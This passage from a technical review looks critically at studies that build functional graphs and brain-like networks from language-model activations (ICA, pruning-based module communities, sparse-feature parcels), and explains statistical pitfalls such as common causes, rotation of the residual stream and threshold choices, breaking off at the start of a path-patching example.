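Perplexity on Wikipedia text is also an indirect measure of reasoning. The researchers tested pruned versions of Qwen3-8B on grid-transformation puzzles, but they checked only whether the output had the right shape. On one type of puzzle, the shape was wrong in 6 percent of cases for the intact model, 34 percent with SparseGPT alone and 29 percent with the new method. Graphs from questions on school mathematics, science and general knowledge worked about equally well for pruning, so the scores may describe something general about a model's heads and layers rather than anything specific to reasoning.

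To test the structure itself, researchers could compare two sets of heads that seem equally important, choosing one whose removal lowers the small-world index and another whose removal leaves it almost unchanged. If the structure supports reasoning, removing the first set should impair reasoning more.

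## Do language models contain networks like those of the brain?

In brain imaging, a functional network is a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together. The best known is the default mode network, which is more active when people rest than when they work on a demanding task. Several research teams have looked for similar sets of components in language models, and some conclude that the models are organised like brains. Their experiments give good evidence that components act in groups, but much weaker evidence that these groups resemble brain networks.

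### Independent component analysis

A correlation graph compares components in pairs. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead assumes that the recorded signals are mixtures of a few hidden sources, and estimates those sources. For example, if several people talk at once in a room with several microphones, each microphone records a different mixture of voices, and ICA separates the voices. In fMRI, the voxels correspond to the microphones and the networks to the voices.

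Let $X$ contain the recorded signals, with one row per component, and let $S$ contain the sources. Then

$$X = AS$$

where the mixing matrix $A$ gives the weight of each source in each component. The components with large weights for the same source form a network, and one component can belong to several networks.

Suppose three neurons mix two sources over four tokens.

| Signal | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
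|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source $s_1$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Source $s_2$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron a = $2s_1$ | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Neuron b = $s_1 + s_2$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Neuron c = $2s_2$ | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

Neuron b has a correlation of 0.71 with both a and c, which don't correlate with each other. A correlation graph would show a chain from a through b to c, whereas ICA would put a and b in one network and b and c in another.

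ICA has to find the sources from the neurons' signals alone. It usually starts by converting these signals into uncorrelated ones of equal variance, but many sets of signals meet that condition. In the example, the independent sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ only take the values 1 and −1. The signals $s_1 + s_2$ and $s_1 - s_2$ are also uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, because whenever one is non-zero the other is zero. A common algorithm called FastICA looks for combinations of the signals whose distributions are as far from a bell curve as possible, since mixing independent signals usually brings the distribution closer to one. For instance, $s_1 + s_2$ is most often 0, the middle of its range.

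This version of ICA makes the time courses independent. Brain researchers more often use spatial ICA, which makes the maps of the networks independent. In spatial ICA, the networks are in $S$ instead of $A$, as *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) explains.

### Recurring networks in three models

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied FastICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. They treated each number in an MLP's output as the signal of one neuron, so GPT-2 has 12 × 768 = 9,216 "neurons". Like the "hub neurons" of Zheng and colleagues, these are output coordinates rather than MLP neurons in the usual sense.

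They ran ICA on the combined recordings of 100 texts from each of four datasets to get ten template networks. They then analysed another 100 texts from each dataset, one text at a time, and counted the networks that resembled a template. Two networks counted as similar if the neurons they shared made up more than 20 percent of the distinct neurons across the two. Two networks of 30 neurons each would have to share at least 11.

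| Model | News | Encyclopedia | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

The table gives the total number of matches across all ten templates. If each text gave ten networks, each dataset had 1,000, so some of GPT-2's networks for code must have matched several templates. In ChatGLM3-6B, hardly any networks matched a template. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten networks are too few to describe them. That may be right, but they didn't test it. For now, the evidence for recurring networks is strong only in the smallest model.

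The recurrence could also come from a few neurons with very large activations. If a neuron's activations were 100 times as large, its weights in $A$ would be too, and only neurons with large weights count as part of a network. The researchers don't mention rescaling the neurons to equal variance, so the outlier dimensions that may explain the hubs could also appear in many of the networks.

### What happens when the networks are masked?

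Liu and colleagues tested whether the networks matter by masking them one at a time in a version of GPT-2 trained to sort AG News articles into four categories. The unmasked model had an accuracy of 0.8614.

| Network | Neurons masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 0.8538 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.6643 |
| 3 | 57 | 0.8391 |
| 4 | 29 | 0.8439 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.5749 |
| 6 | 29 | 0.8500 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.8482 |
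| 8 | 55 | 0.7042 |
| 9 | 15 | 0.6753 |
| 10 | 72 | 0.8471 |

Masking made little difference for six of the ten networks, lowering accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points. Masking network 1 did less harm than masking a random 15 percent of all neurons (accuracy 0.8487), though the random set was about 37 times as large. Masking network 5, which is nearly the same size as network 1, lowered accuracy by 28.7 points.

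Masking all ten networks together gave 0.5557, barely worse than masking network 5 alone. Masking just a few neurons may therefore cause most of the decline in performance. The ten networks have 366 neurons in total, counting repeats, but ten AG News networks in a companion experiment contained only 86 different neurons. If these are the same networks, the average neuron belongs to more than four of them, so they are hardly separate systems.

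In the two larger models, masking ten networks often reduced accuracy to zero. Guessing would do better, so the models must have stopped giving usable answers. ChatGLM3-6B also had to summarise a news article, and it still wrote a good summary with a random 15 percent of its neurons masked. Masking one network made it write "12,000,000" over and over, but masking the largest network (4,016 of 114,688 neurons) left the summary mostly accurate.

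Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the neurons in the networks and masking the rest. With 1,606 MLP outputs left, or 17 percent, GPT-2's accuracy on AG News was 0.8613, almost the same as before masking. They conclude that a model needs only about 10 percent of these neurons, although some tasks took more. They left the attention heads intact throughout, and they did not test keeping the same number of neurons chosen by activation size. If that simpler method worked as well, ICA would have added little.

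### Comparing model neurons with brain scans

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, compared models directly with brains, using fMRI scans of 59 people listening to a story. They ran the transcript through BERT and three generations of Llama. For each model, they summarised the signals of all MLP output neurons (131,072 in Llama) as 64 typical time courses, then used these to predict the activity of each voxel. They assigned each neuron to the time course with the largest weight in its signal. If a time course also helped to predict the voxels of a known brain network, they linked its neurons to that network.

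One time course from Llama 3, for example, was associated with higher activity in the language network and the salience network, which responds to important events, and with lower activity in part of the visual cortex. Time courses from the four models were associated with largely the same brain networks.

However, the models and the listeners followed the same story, so anything that changes during it, such as a pause or a new topic, could affect both and create a link between them. The agreement among the models is also less surprising because the people and the story were the same for every model. Repeating the analysis with untrained models would show how much of the correspondence depends on what the models have learned.

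### Do communities of modules match human skills?

If models had networks for memory or social understanding, as brains do, their communities should correspond to such skills. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) tested this in three variants of Llama 2. The nodes in its graphs are modules, blocks of weights within a layer, and the links come from pruning instead of correlated activations.

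1. ChatGPT 3.5 listed the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets.
2. The researchers pruned the model separately for each dataset and recorded what share of each module's weights survived. They multiplied this share by 1 minus the change in accuracy. If accuracy changed by 0.1 and a module kept 60 percent of its weights, its importance for that dataset was 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.
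3. They combined the two sets of results, so that a module has a strong link to a skill if it is important for datasets that need the skill. Two modules have a strong link to each other if they are important for the same skills.

The Louvain method then grouped the skills into communities, and separately grouped the modules. The communities of skills didn't match the human categories, which include memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The communities of modules differed in their mix of skills, but those differences didn't match the human categories either.

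This could reflect the labels as much as the models. If ChatGPT lists reasoning and working memory for nearly the same questions, the analysis will link both skills to nearly the same modules, even if the model handles them separately.

Bhandari and colleagues also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on particular datasets. They trained either the community of modules that matched a dataset's skills, a random set of modules of the same size, or all modules. Training the matching community changed the weights most but gave no clear advantage in accuracy over the random set, and training all modules gave the highest accuracy. The researchers conclude that skills in these models are distributed. They compare the models to the brains of birds and small mammals rather than to the human brain, and say that specialised regions in those animals' brains depend heavily on one another.

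The fine-tuning results don't fully support that conclusion. Training all modules adjusts more weights, so it would probably work best even if skills were local. Fine-tuning also tests where a model can learn something new, which may not be where it already performs the skill. ROME edits raised the same problem because they also worked in layers where causal tracing had not located the fact.

The results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues, who found MLP neurons that mattered much more for one domain than for others. A module is much larger than a neuron, so it may contain specialised neurons for several skills.

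Groups correspond more closely to skills when the units are sparse features. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped the features of Gemma2-2B by their responses to many tasks and called the groups parcels, after the regions of a brain atlas. The texts that most activated a parcel were more similar to one another than to the texts that most activated other parcels (average similarity 0.638 versus 0.433), and parcels in different models matched better than chance.

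Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability lowered the probability of the right answer more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. However, the researchers had already used the effects of interventions to help decide which parcels belonged to which capability, so the test is only convincing if the two steps used different examples. The number of parcels, 270, may not reflect a natural division of the model, because it was the best of several values between 10 and 300 and lies close to the upper limit. The researchers say that the comparison with the brain doesn't imply biological equivalence.

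### Modules for countries, words and relations

Deng and colleagues also use the term "modules", but for much narrower groups of correlated sparse features that they found within single prompts. They tested these groups in Gemma 2 2B by changing the model's answers. A typical prompt gave several groups, but only two or three had a large effect on the output when they ablated them.

Given a prompt asking for the capital of China, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 percent. After the researchers ablated the group for China, the most likely answers were other capitals: Madrid (39 percent), Warsaw (10 percent) and Rome (9.5 percent). When they ablated the group for capital cities instead, "the" became the most likely continuation, followed by "China".

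They next tried to steer the model to a different answer by ablating one module and amplifying another. Steering succeeded if the model gave the answer that fits the amplified module. In a question about China's language, for example, they ablated the module for China and amplified the one for Nigeria, and the model gave "English" a probability of 71 percent. They worded the prompts differently from those in which they had found the modules.

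| What they tried to change | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, such as China to Nigeria | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation, such as capital to language | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The verb tasks show the limits of the method. Steering the model towards the first letter of a verb worked in 81 percent of cases, but steering it towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. The success rate also varied by verb and was only 6 percent for "possess".

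These experiments provide the best causal evidence for groups found through co-activation, but the correlations only supplied candidates. For country facts, the researchers ablated the candidate groups and picked those that changed the answer as expected. For the other tasks, they had to combine several groups. Automatically generated descriptions of the features were little help, since none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

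Some of the successes may also have a simple explanation. Features can correlate merely because they respond to the same word, so the module for China may consist mainly of features that respond to "China" in successive layers. Replacing it with the module for Nigeria would then be much like changing the word in the prompt. This would fit the finding that concept modules usually start in the first layer, but it explains less about the modules for relations, which are concentrated in later layers. Either way, a module for a single country is far more specific than a brain network such as the default mode network, which takes part in many activities.

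### Which similarities are specific to brains?

Deng and Jin make the strongest claim of likeness. They report that their co-activation graphs of Gemma 3, in both the 270M and the 1B model, have four properties known from the cortex:

- small-world structure
- division into communities
- scale-free hubs, which means that the number of nodes with degree $k$ falls roughly as a power of $k$, so that a few nodes have an enormous number of edges
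- a mismatch between structural and functional connectivity

In their abstract, Deng and Jin call the values quantitatively similar, but they don't give the values or name the null models. It is also unclear whether they are comparing the two models with each other or with the cortex. They do report a fractal dimension of about 1.35 at scales smaller than a community. This means that doubling the width of the boxes used to cover part of the graph reduces the number of boxes needed to about 39 percent of the original number.

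Similar values would be hard to interpret in any case, because the small-world index depends on the size of the graph. In a random graph of $n$ nodes with $k$ edges each, the clustering coefficient is about $k/(n-1)$. With 20 edges per node, that is 0.05 for 400 brain regions but only 0.0012 for 16,384 features. If both real graphs had a clustering coefficient of 0.3, the brain's would be 6 times that of a matching random graph, and the model's about 246 times. A fair comparison needs graphs of similar size and density.

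Even with matched graphs, most of these properties aren't specific to brains, so finding them in a language model doesn't show that it is organised like one. In 1998, Watts and Strogatz found small-world structure in the collaborations of film actors and in a power grid, as well as in the nervous system of *C. elegans*. *Structure Before Sampling* (2026) reports it in a graph whose nodes are recorded utterances. For Bangla recordings, the average path length was 3.72, compared with 3.61 in random graphs, while clustering was 10 to 100 times as high. The graph also had hubs, and its modularity was 0.470, compared with 0.172 in randomised graphs with the same degrees. English recordings gave similar results.

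Such patterns arise easily in graphs whose edges represent similarity, and the recordings suggest that language itself may contribute. Words about medicine tend to occur in the same texts, so features that respond to them will be active together and form a community. Function words occur in nearly every text, so a feature that responds to them can become a hub. It would be useful to compare the model's graph with a graph of the words in its training text, because only structure missing from the word graph would have to come from the model.

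The mismatch between structural and functional connectivity may follow from the architecture. Transcoder features in the same layer are computed in parallel, so none of them can influence another during a single run. Every edge in a graph of one layer therefore links features that are correlated but not directly connected. In the cortex, the mismatch is more informative because regions are often directly connected, so researchers can ask why some connected regions correlate more than others.

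Language models also appear to resemble brains spatially. Li and colleagues found that sparse features that are active together also lie close together in activation space, in clusters they call "lobes". But distance in a brain is physical, and long axons take up space and energy, whereas two features in a model are close if their directions are similar. Features with similar directions tend to respond to the same activations, so some agreement between closeness and co-activation is expected, and the model needs no extra space or energy for features that are farther apart.

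Brain networks also recur in roughly the same places in different people. Models seem to vary more. *FNF* (2026) uses networks found by spatial ICA as a fingerprint to tell whether two models belong to the same family, which works only if the networks differ between families. The parcels in sparse features were partly shared between Gemma and Llama models, so the models may have some common organisation, but it is not a fixed set of networks like the one researchers find in human brains.

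Liu and colleagues compare the networks that recur across different kinds of text to the default mode network, which takes part in many cognitive tasks. But a component for punctuation would also be active in all kinds of text. The distinguishing feature of the default mode network is that its activity falls when people turn to a demanding task. This has no obvious counterpart in a language model, because the model computes nothing between prompts.

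## When does a functional graph mislead?

An edge in a functional graph can suggest a connection that doesn't exist, even if the researcher records every activation exactly. The simplest reason is that two components' activations can correlate because a third component affects both.

### A common cause

Suppose component A affects components B and C, which don't affect each other. Let $a$, $e_B$ and $e_C$ be independent random quantities with a variance of 1, and let

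$$A = a, \qquad B = a + e_B, \qquad C = a + e_C$$

B and C each have a variance of 2. Their covariance is 1, since they share only $a$, so they correlate at 0.5. A correlates with each of them at $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. At a cut-off of 0.4, all three pairs get an edge, even though B and C have no real connection between them.

An intervention would show that the edge between B and C is false. If we set B to a new value, C doesn't change, because it depends only on $a$ and $e_C$. If we change A, both B and C change.

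A cut-off of 0.6 would remove the false edge, but only because the real connections here are strong. Suppose A also has a weak effect on a component D, with $D = 0.3a + e_D$, where $e_D$ is another independent quantity with variance 1. A and D correlate at only 0.29, so any cut-off that keeps this real connection also keeps the false edge between B and C.

Partial correlation works better. It measures how strongly B and C still correlate after we account for A:

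$$r_{BC|A} = \frac{r_{BC} - r_{AB}\,r_{AC}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{AB}^2}\,\sqrt{1 - r_{AC}^2}}$$

The numerator is 0.5 − 0.71 × 0.71, which is 0 with unrounded values, so the false edge disappears. The partial correlation of A and B given C is still 0.58, so the real connection remains. In brain scans of 100 people, connectivity measures that remove indirect effects this way matched the physical wiring better than ordinary correlations did, according to *Revisiting correlation-based functional connectivity and its relationship with structural connectivity*.

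### What partial correlation needs

Partial correlation works only if the researcher has measured every common cause. If nobody records A, the common cause of B and C, the correlation of 0.5 between them remains. If A is recorded with noise of variance 1, the partial correlation is 0.33, because the noisy recording captures only part of A's influence. Activations have no measurement noise, but averaging a component over many tokens or leaving out an autoencoder's reconstruction error can have a similar effect.

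In a graph of a single layer, the common causes are missing altogether, because they lie in earlier layers and in the text.

Partial correlation also needs enough data. It accounts for all other nodes at once by using the inverse $P$ of the covariance matrix, and its value for nodes $i$ and $j$ is $-P_{ij}/\sqrt{P_{ii}P_{jj}}$. The inverse exists only if there are more observations than nodes. Zheng and colleagues' graphs of GPT-2 small have 768 nodes, and many of their texts have fewer tokens than that. Running the model on more text is easy, but pooling texts gives a single graph, and predicting each text's perplexity requires one graph per text.

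*Clustering Coefficients for Correlation Networks* (Masuda, Sakaki et al., 2018) proposes a compromise that accounts for one node at a time. Each node's coefficient is a weighted average of the absolute partial correlations between every two other nodes given that node, with more weight on pairs in which both nodes correlate strongly with it. In the example of A, B and C, this reduces the false clustering but doesn't remove it. The ordinary clustering coefficient is 1 for every node, while the new one is 0 for A and 0.58 for B and C, an average of 0.38.

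Controlling for the wrong component can create a false edge. Suppose B and C both affect a component F, with $F = B + C + e_F$, where B, C and $e_F$ are independent and each have a variance of 1. B and C don't correlate, but their partial correlation given F is −0.5, because for a given value of F, a higher B makes a lower C more likely. Brain researchers often don't know which region affects which. In a transformer, the order of the layers is known, so researchers can avoid this mistake by controlling only for components in earlier layers.

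### Why correlation graphs look clustered

*On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity* (Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore, 2012) showed that networks built from correlations are inherently more clustered than random ones. If A correlates with both B and C at $r$, then B and C must correlate at $2r^2 - 1$ or more, which is 0.62 when $r = 0.9$. Two strong edges from the same node therefore tend to form part of a triangle, whatever the wiring. In the common-cause example, the correlation graph has a clustering coefficient of 1, although the real wiring has no triangles and so a coefficient of 0.

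Randomising a graph by swapping edges ignores the constraint that correlations place on one another. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C must have a correlation above 0.6. At a cut-off of 0.6, a swap can still remove the edge between B and C and keep the other two, although no set of activations with those correlations could produce that graph. The randomised graphs then tend to have too few triangles, which makes the real graph look unusually clustered. A better null model generates unrelated random signals, correlates them and applies the same threshold, so that the constraint affects both graphs. Masuda and colleagues note that null models of this kind do not determine which threshold to use.

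A small-world index slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model's components are unusually organised. The constraint is less likely to explain why Huang and colleagues found higher indices in better models, because they built all the graphs the same way. But it could contribute to the difference if the heads of better models correlate more strongly.

Clustering and hubs are also hard to separate. Masuda and colleagues found that a brain region's ordinary clustering coefficient depended strongly on how well connected the region was, so the coefficient may add little information beyond that.

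### Rotating the residual stream

In graphs of residual-stream coordinates, the edges also depend on which coordinates we use. Units n1 and n2 from the earlier example correlate at 0.8 over five tokens. We can describe the same activations by the sum and difference of the two units.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1, minus its average | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
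| n2, minus its average | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | −3 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The products of the last two rows add up to 0, so the sum and the difference don't correlate. Switching to them only rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees and changes their scale, which loses no information but removes the edge from the graph.

Principal component analysis does the same for any number of coordinates by finding a rotation $Q$ that removes every correlation in a given sample of activations. The resulting graph has no edges. Some correlations would return if the same rotation were applied to activations from other texts.

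This might not matter if the model needed its original coordinates. But Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that a large class of transformers can be rewritten in rotated coordinates without changing their outputs. Models such as Llama and Qwen normalise the residual stream with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by a number proportional to its length. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so

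$$\text{RMSNorm}(Qx) = Q\,\text{RMSNorm}(x)$$

To rewrite the model, we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$ and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse rotation, $Q^{\top}$. The two cancel, since $W_{in}Q^{\top}Qx = W_{in}x$. RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, so we first move these scales into the next matrix. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates, but Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move that step into the neighbouring matrices too.

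Engineers already use this freedom to compress models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated Llama-2 70B to its principal components and deleted the minor ones, removing up to 25 percent of the parameters while keeping 99 percent of its zero-shot performance. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove outliers so that a model can run on four-bit numbers.

Two models that give the same answer to every prompt can therefore have very different functional graphs, one dense and the other empty. Hubs can change as well. In the earlier example of a massive activation, one coordinate had the value 8,000 at the first token of a 500-token text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose residual stream has 1,536 coordinates, a random rotation would spread this value over all of them, with a magnitude of roughly 200 each. If the coordinates' activations at the other tokens are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, two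 such coordinates would correlate at about 0.99 or −0.99. The graph would then have strong edges almost everywhere instead of one hub.

This makes it harder to interpret a hub as a part of the model with its own function. It doesn't invalidate Zheng and colleagues' predictions of perplexity, because a probe can learn from any fixed set of coordinates.

### Does training favour particular coordinates?

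If training did not favor particular coordinates, an activation vector's values would roughly follow a bell curve. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested this in a 200-million-parameter model by measuring kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher if extreme values are more common. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had values above 6 or below −6.

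To find the cause, they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, but the extreme values remained. Rotating the trained model barely changed its prediction error, so numerical rounding probably wasn't the cause either. They also trained a model with a fixed rotation between its layers and the residual stream. It performed as well as the original, but the extreme values appeared only in the coordinates used inside the layers. When every layer had a different rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared.

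Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the optimiser most often used to train language models. Adam adjusts the size of the update separately for each weight, so it treats the coordinates in which the weights are stored differently from other directions. They didn't consider the case proven, but later experiments support it:

- In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a model with 12 million parameters had no preferred coordinates when stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser, replaced Adam.
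- *From Attention to Activation* introduces OrthoAdam, which does Adam's calculations in rotated coordinates. It nearly eliminated the outliers.

The preference may therefore depend on how a developer trains the model. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) predicts a similar dependence on coordinates for the optimisers RMSProp and Lion, but not for Muon or Shampoo. The coordinates can also affect training speed. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotating all of GPT-2's parameters together slowed training with Adam by 16 percent.

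Rotation spreads a large activation over many coordinates but preserves the vector's length, so such results show only that the model doesn't need to keep the activation in one coordinate. This is compatible with the severe damage from zeroing outliers. *S2D* (2026) concludes from these results that the extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of training and that models don't need them. That conclusion is too strong if it means that the underlying activation vector is unnecessary.

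A model's ordinary coordinates also seem slightly privileged. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia et al., 2026) compared Pythia-160M with other language models on 627 sentences. It matched each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation on sentences not used for the matching. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the correlation was higher with the original coordinates in all 12 comparisons. The original coordinates also matched brain activity better than randomly rotated ones.

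But the original coordinates matched much less well than the best rotation the researchers found, so they call the original coordinates "partially canonical". The coordinates aren't completely arbitrary, but most of the agreement between models doesn't depend on them. Anyone who reports a pattern among residual-stream coordinates should therefore repeat the analysis after several random rotations. If the pattern is just as strong, it isn't specific to the model's own coordinates.

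### Do heads and sparse features avoid the problem?

Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect a graph of attention heads. The matrices that compute a head's queries, keys and values undo the rotation, so all three stay the same. MLP neurons also keep their activations. But rotating the neurons themselves would change the model, because each neuron applies its activation function to a single number.

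The coordinates within a head are still partly arbitrary. In many models, doubling part of a head's queries and halving the matching part of its keys doesn't change where the head attends. Such rescaling doesn't affect the canonical correlations in SVCCA, but it can affect the earlier step, which keeps the directions with the most variance. Huang and colleagues' graphs therefore avoid most of the coordinate problem, though two heads can still correlate because of a common cause.

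Sparse features also keep their activations if the autoencoder is rotated along with the stream, but they depend on how the autoencoder was trained. *A Path Already Walked* cites work suggesting that autoencoders may not find a canonical (single correct) set of features. Suppose one autoencoder has a feature for capital cities, while a larger one has separate features for European and Asian capitals. The first graph has one node with many edges, and the second has two nodes with fewer edges each, perhaps with no edge between them if texts rarely mention both kinds of capital. A finding is more convincing if it appears with several autoencoders of different sizes.

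### Position, word frequency and the choice of prompts

A common cause can also be a token's position in the text rather than a component of the model. Suppose two unrelated units both become more active towards the end of a text. If this trend accounts for half of each unit's variance, they correlate at 0.5, just like B and C. Researchers can remove the trend by subtracting from each activation the unit's average at that position over many texts.

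Word frequency could have a similar effect. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a high correlation between the size of outlier coordinates and how often a token occurs in the training data. Two coordinates that respond to frequency would correlate on almost any text.

A functional graph can also mislead because neighbouring tokens often have similar activations, so 500 tokens provide less evidence than 500 independent observations. If each unit's activation correlates at 0.9 with its value one token earlier, and this similarity fades steadily with distance, the 500 tokens provide only about as much evidence as 50 independent observations. About a third of unrelated pairs would then correlate above 0.14 or below −0.14 by chance. A null model that shuffles the tokens separately for each unit removes the similarity between neighbouring tokens,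 so it underestimates the size of chance correlations. Shifting one unit's activations along the text instead mostly preserves this similarity.

The choice of prompts can also create edges. Suppose two units are uncorrelated within English text and within French text, but both have an average activation of 0 in English and 2 in French, with a variance of 1 in each. They then correlate at 0.5 in an equal mixture of the two. The edge correctly shows that both units respond to the language, but it isn't evidence that one influences the other. A functional graph therefore describes a model's activity on a particular set of prompts.

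### Thresholds and signs

The earlier example of four units shows how much preprocessing can matter. Its clustering coefficient depends on the cut-off and on how we treat negative correlations and nodes with fewer than two neighbours. Masuda and colleagues leave such nodes out instead of counting them as 0.

| Correlations kept | Coefficient if these nodes count as 0 | Coefficient if we leave them out |
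|---|---|---|
| At least 0.7 | 0 | Undefined |
| Absolute value at least 0.7 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Absolute value at least 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

All the values come from the same 20 activations. A large graph would usually vary less. But Masuda and colleagues point out that clustering in brain graphs also depends considerably on the threshold, and that researchers disagree on how to treat negative correlations.

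Comparing models at the same correlation cut-off is especially risky because a model with stronger correlations overall gets a graph with more edges, which by itself tends to raise clustering and shorten paths. Density matching avoids this by keeping the same share of node pairs as edges in every graph. However, in a model with few strong correlations, it turns weak ones into edges, and some of those may be due to chance.

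Researchers can also repeat the analysis at many densities and with different ways of handling signs. A difference between two models is more convincing if it appears at every density from 5 to 40 percent than if it appears only at 25 percent. But repeating the analysis can't reveal an error that affects every version of it. For instance, the false edge between B and C is present at every cut-off up to 0.5.

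### Topology without a threshold

*Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks* (Songdechakraiwut and Wu, 2025) avoids choosing a threshold by using persistent homology, a method for measuring which features of a shape persist as the scale changes. The method starts with a graph that contains every edge, weighted by the absolute value of its correlation. As the cut-off rises, the edges disappear one by one, weakest first. Each removal either breaks a cycle or splits off part of the graph, and the method records the cut-off at which this happens.

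In the common-cause example, removing the edge between B and C at 0.5 breaks the only cycle. At 0.71, the other two edges disappear and the graph splits into three parts. This gives one list for cycles (0.5) and one for separate parts (0.71, 0.71). To compare two graphs with the same number of nodes, the researchers sort the lists and measure the differences between matching entries.

The method uses all the correlations, but it doesn't distinguish real connections from false ones. The cycle in the example exists only because of the false edge.

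They tested the method on small image classifiers, using only neurons in fully connected layers. For each of three image datasets, they trained 20 networks with each of four training methods, then sorted the 80 resulting graphs into four groups without using the training-method labels. They scored the groups by purity, the share of graphs whose networks were trained with the most common method in their group.

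| Dataset | Purity with the full correlation matrix | Purity with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The training method clearly affects the correlations, but the full correlation matrix is a weak baseline for the new method, which ignores how the neurons are numbered. Comparing matrices entry by entry makes little sense because neuron 5 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 5 in another.

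A sorted list of all the correlations would ignore it too. For the MNIST networks, which have 192 neurons each, the new method records 18,336 values, and all but 191 of them are in the list for cycles. The method therefore comes close to comparing the overall strength of the correlations. If a sorted list worked equally well, the groups would reflect that strength rather than the shape of the graph.

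The calculation is fast enough for graphs with thousands of nodes, so researchers could try it on language models, though Songdechakraiwut and Wu didn't.

### The graph contract

*A Path Already Walked* proposes that researchers fix and declare their choices in a "graph contract". The table lists the contract's five parts, with Huang and colleagues' study of attention heads as an example.

| What to declare | Example |
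|---|---|
| The nodes | Attention heads |
| How measurements become edges, including signs and directions | Similarity of queries, without sign or direction; strongest 25 percent of pairs |
| The prompts | 400 questions from DRE-Bench |
| The null model | Randomised graphs |
| The behaviour the graph should predict | Loss on the correct answers |

The paper also warns that so many choices give researchers many chances to find a pattern by accident. It recommends confirming a pattern on data that were not used to find it.

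*A Path Already Walked*, an anonymous paper, reports no experiments, so its proposal is untested. A personal website lists it as under review for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the conference's website has an entry for it, which suggests the workshop accepted it. The workshop doesn't publish formal proceedings and welcomes work at any stage, according to its announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*.

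The paper describes eight possible tests and says what result would count as a failure in each. One concerns a rich club, a group of hubs that have unusually many edges among themselves. Let $\Phi(k)$ be the share of possible edges that exist among nodes with a degree above $k$. The test divides this by the average for randomised graphs in which every node keeps its degree:

$$\Phi_{norm}(k) = \frac{\Phi(k)}{\Phi_{rand}(k)}$$

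If 20 hubs have 152 of the 190 possible edges among themselves, $\Phi$ is 0.8. If the average for the randomised graphs is 0.64, the ratio is 1.25. The claim fails if the ratio is 1 or less, or if the hubs overlap with important components no more than chance would predict. In a correlation graph, a common cause can raise the ratio by linking the hubs to one another. The overlap test is therefore essential, though outlier coordinates might pass it too.

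Another test is to check whether communities in the graph match functions that researchers have labelled independently, such as copying a word or refusing a request. The graph fails if the match is no better than chance. Bhandari and colleagues made a similar comparison with broad human skills and found no match, possibly because of the labels.

For graphs of attention heads, *A Path Already Walked* adds that a graph measure should improve on predictions made from the number of components alone. Huang and colleagues' small-world index has not yet been shown to improve on predictions made from model size alone.

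## Can interventions supply the connections in the graph?

Researchers can build a graph of effective connectivity by changing one component at a time and drawing an edge to each component that responds.

There are several ways to define such an edge, though, and they can give different answers for the same two components.

### Path patching on three components

Ordinary activation patching changes a component's output for everything that comes after it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their study of GPT-2 small, changes only what one component sends to another.

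Suppose A affects B and C, and B also affects C, with $B = 2A$ and $C = A + 3B$. A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The researcher starts from the clean run and decides separately which value of A reaches B and which reaches C.

| Where A's corrupted value goes | B | C |
|---|---|---|
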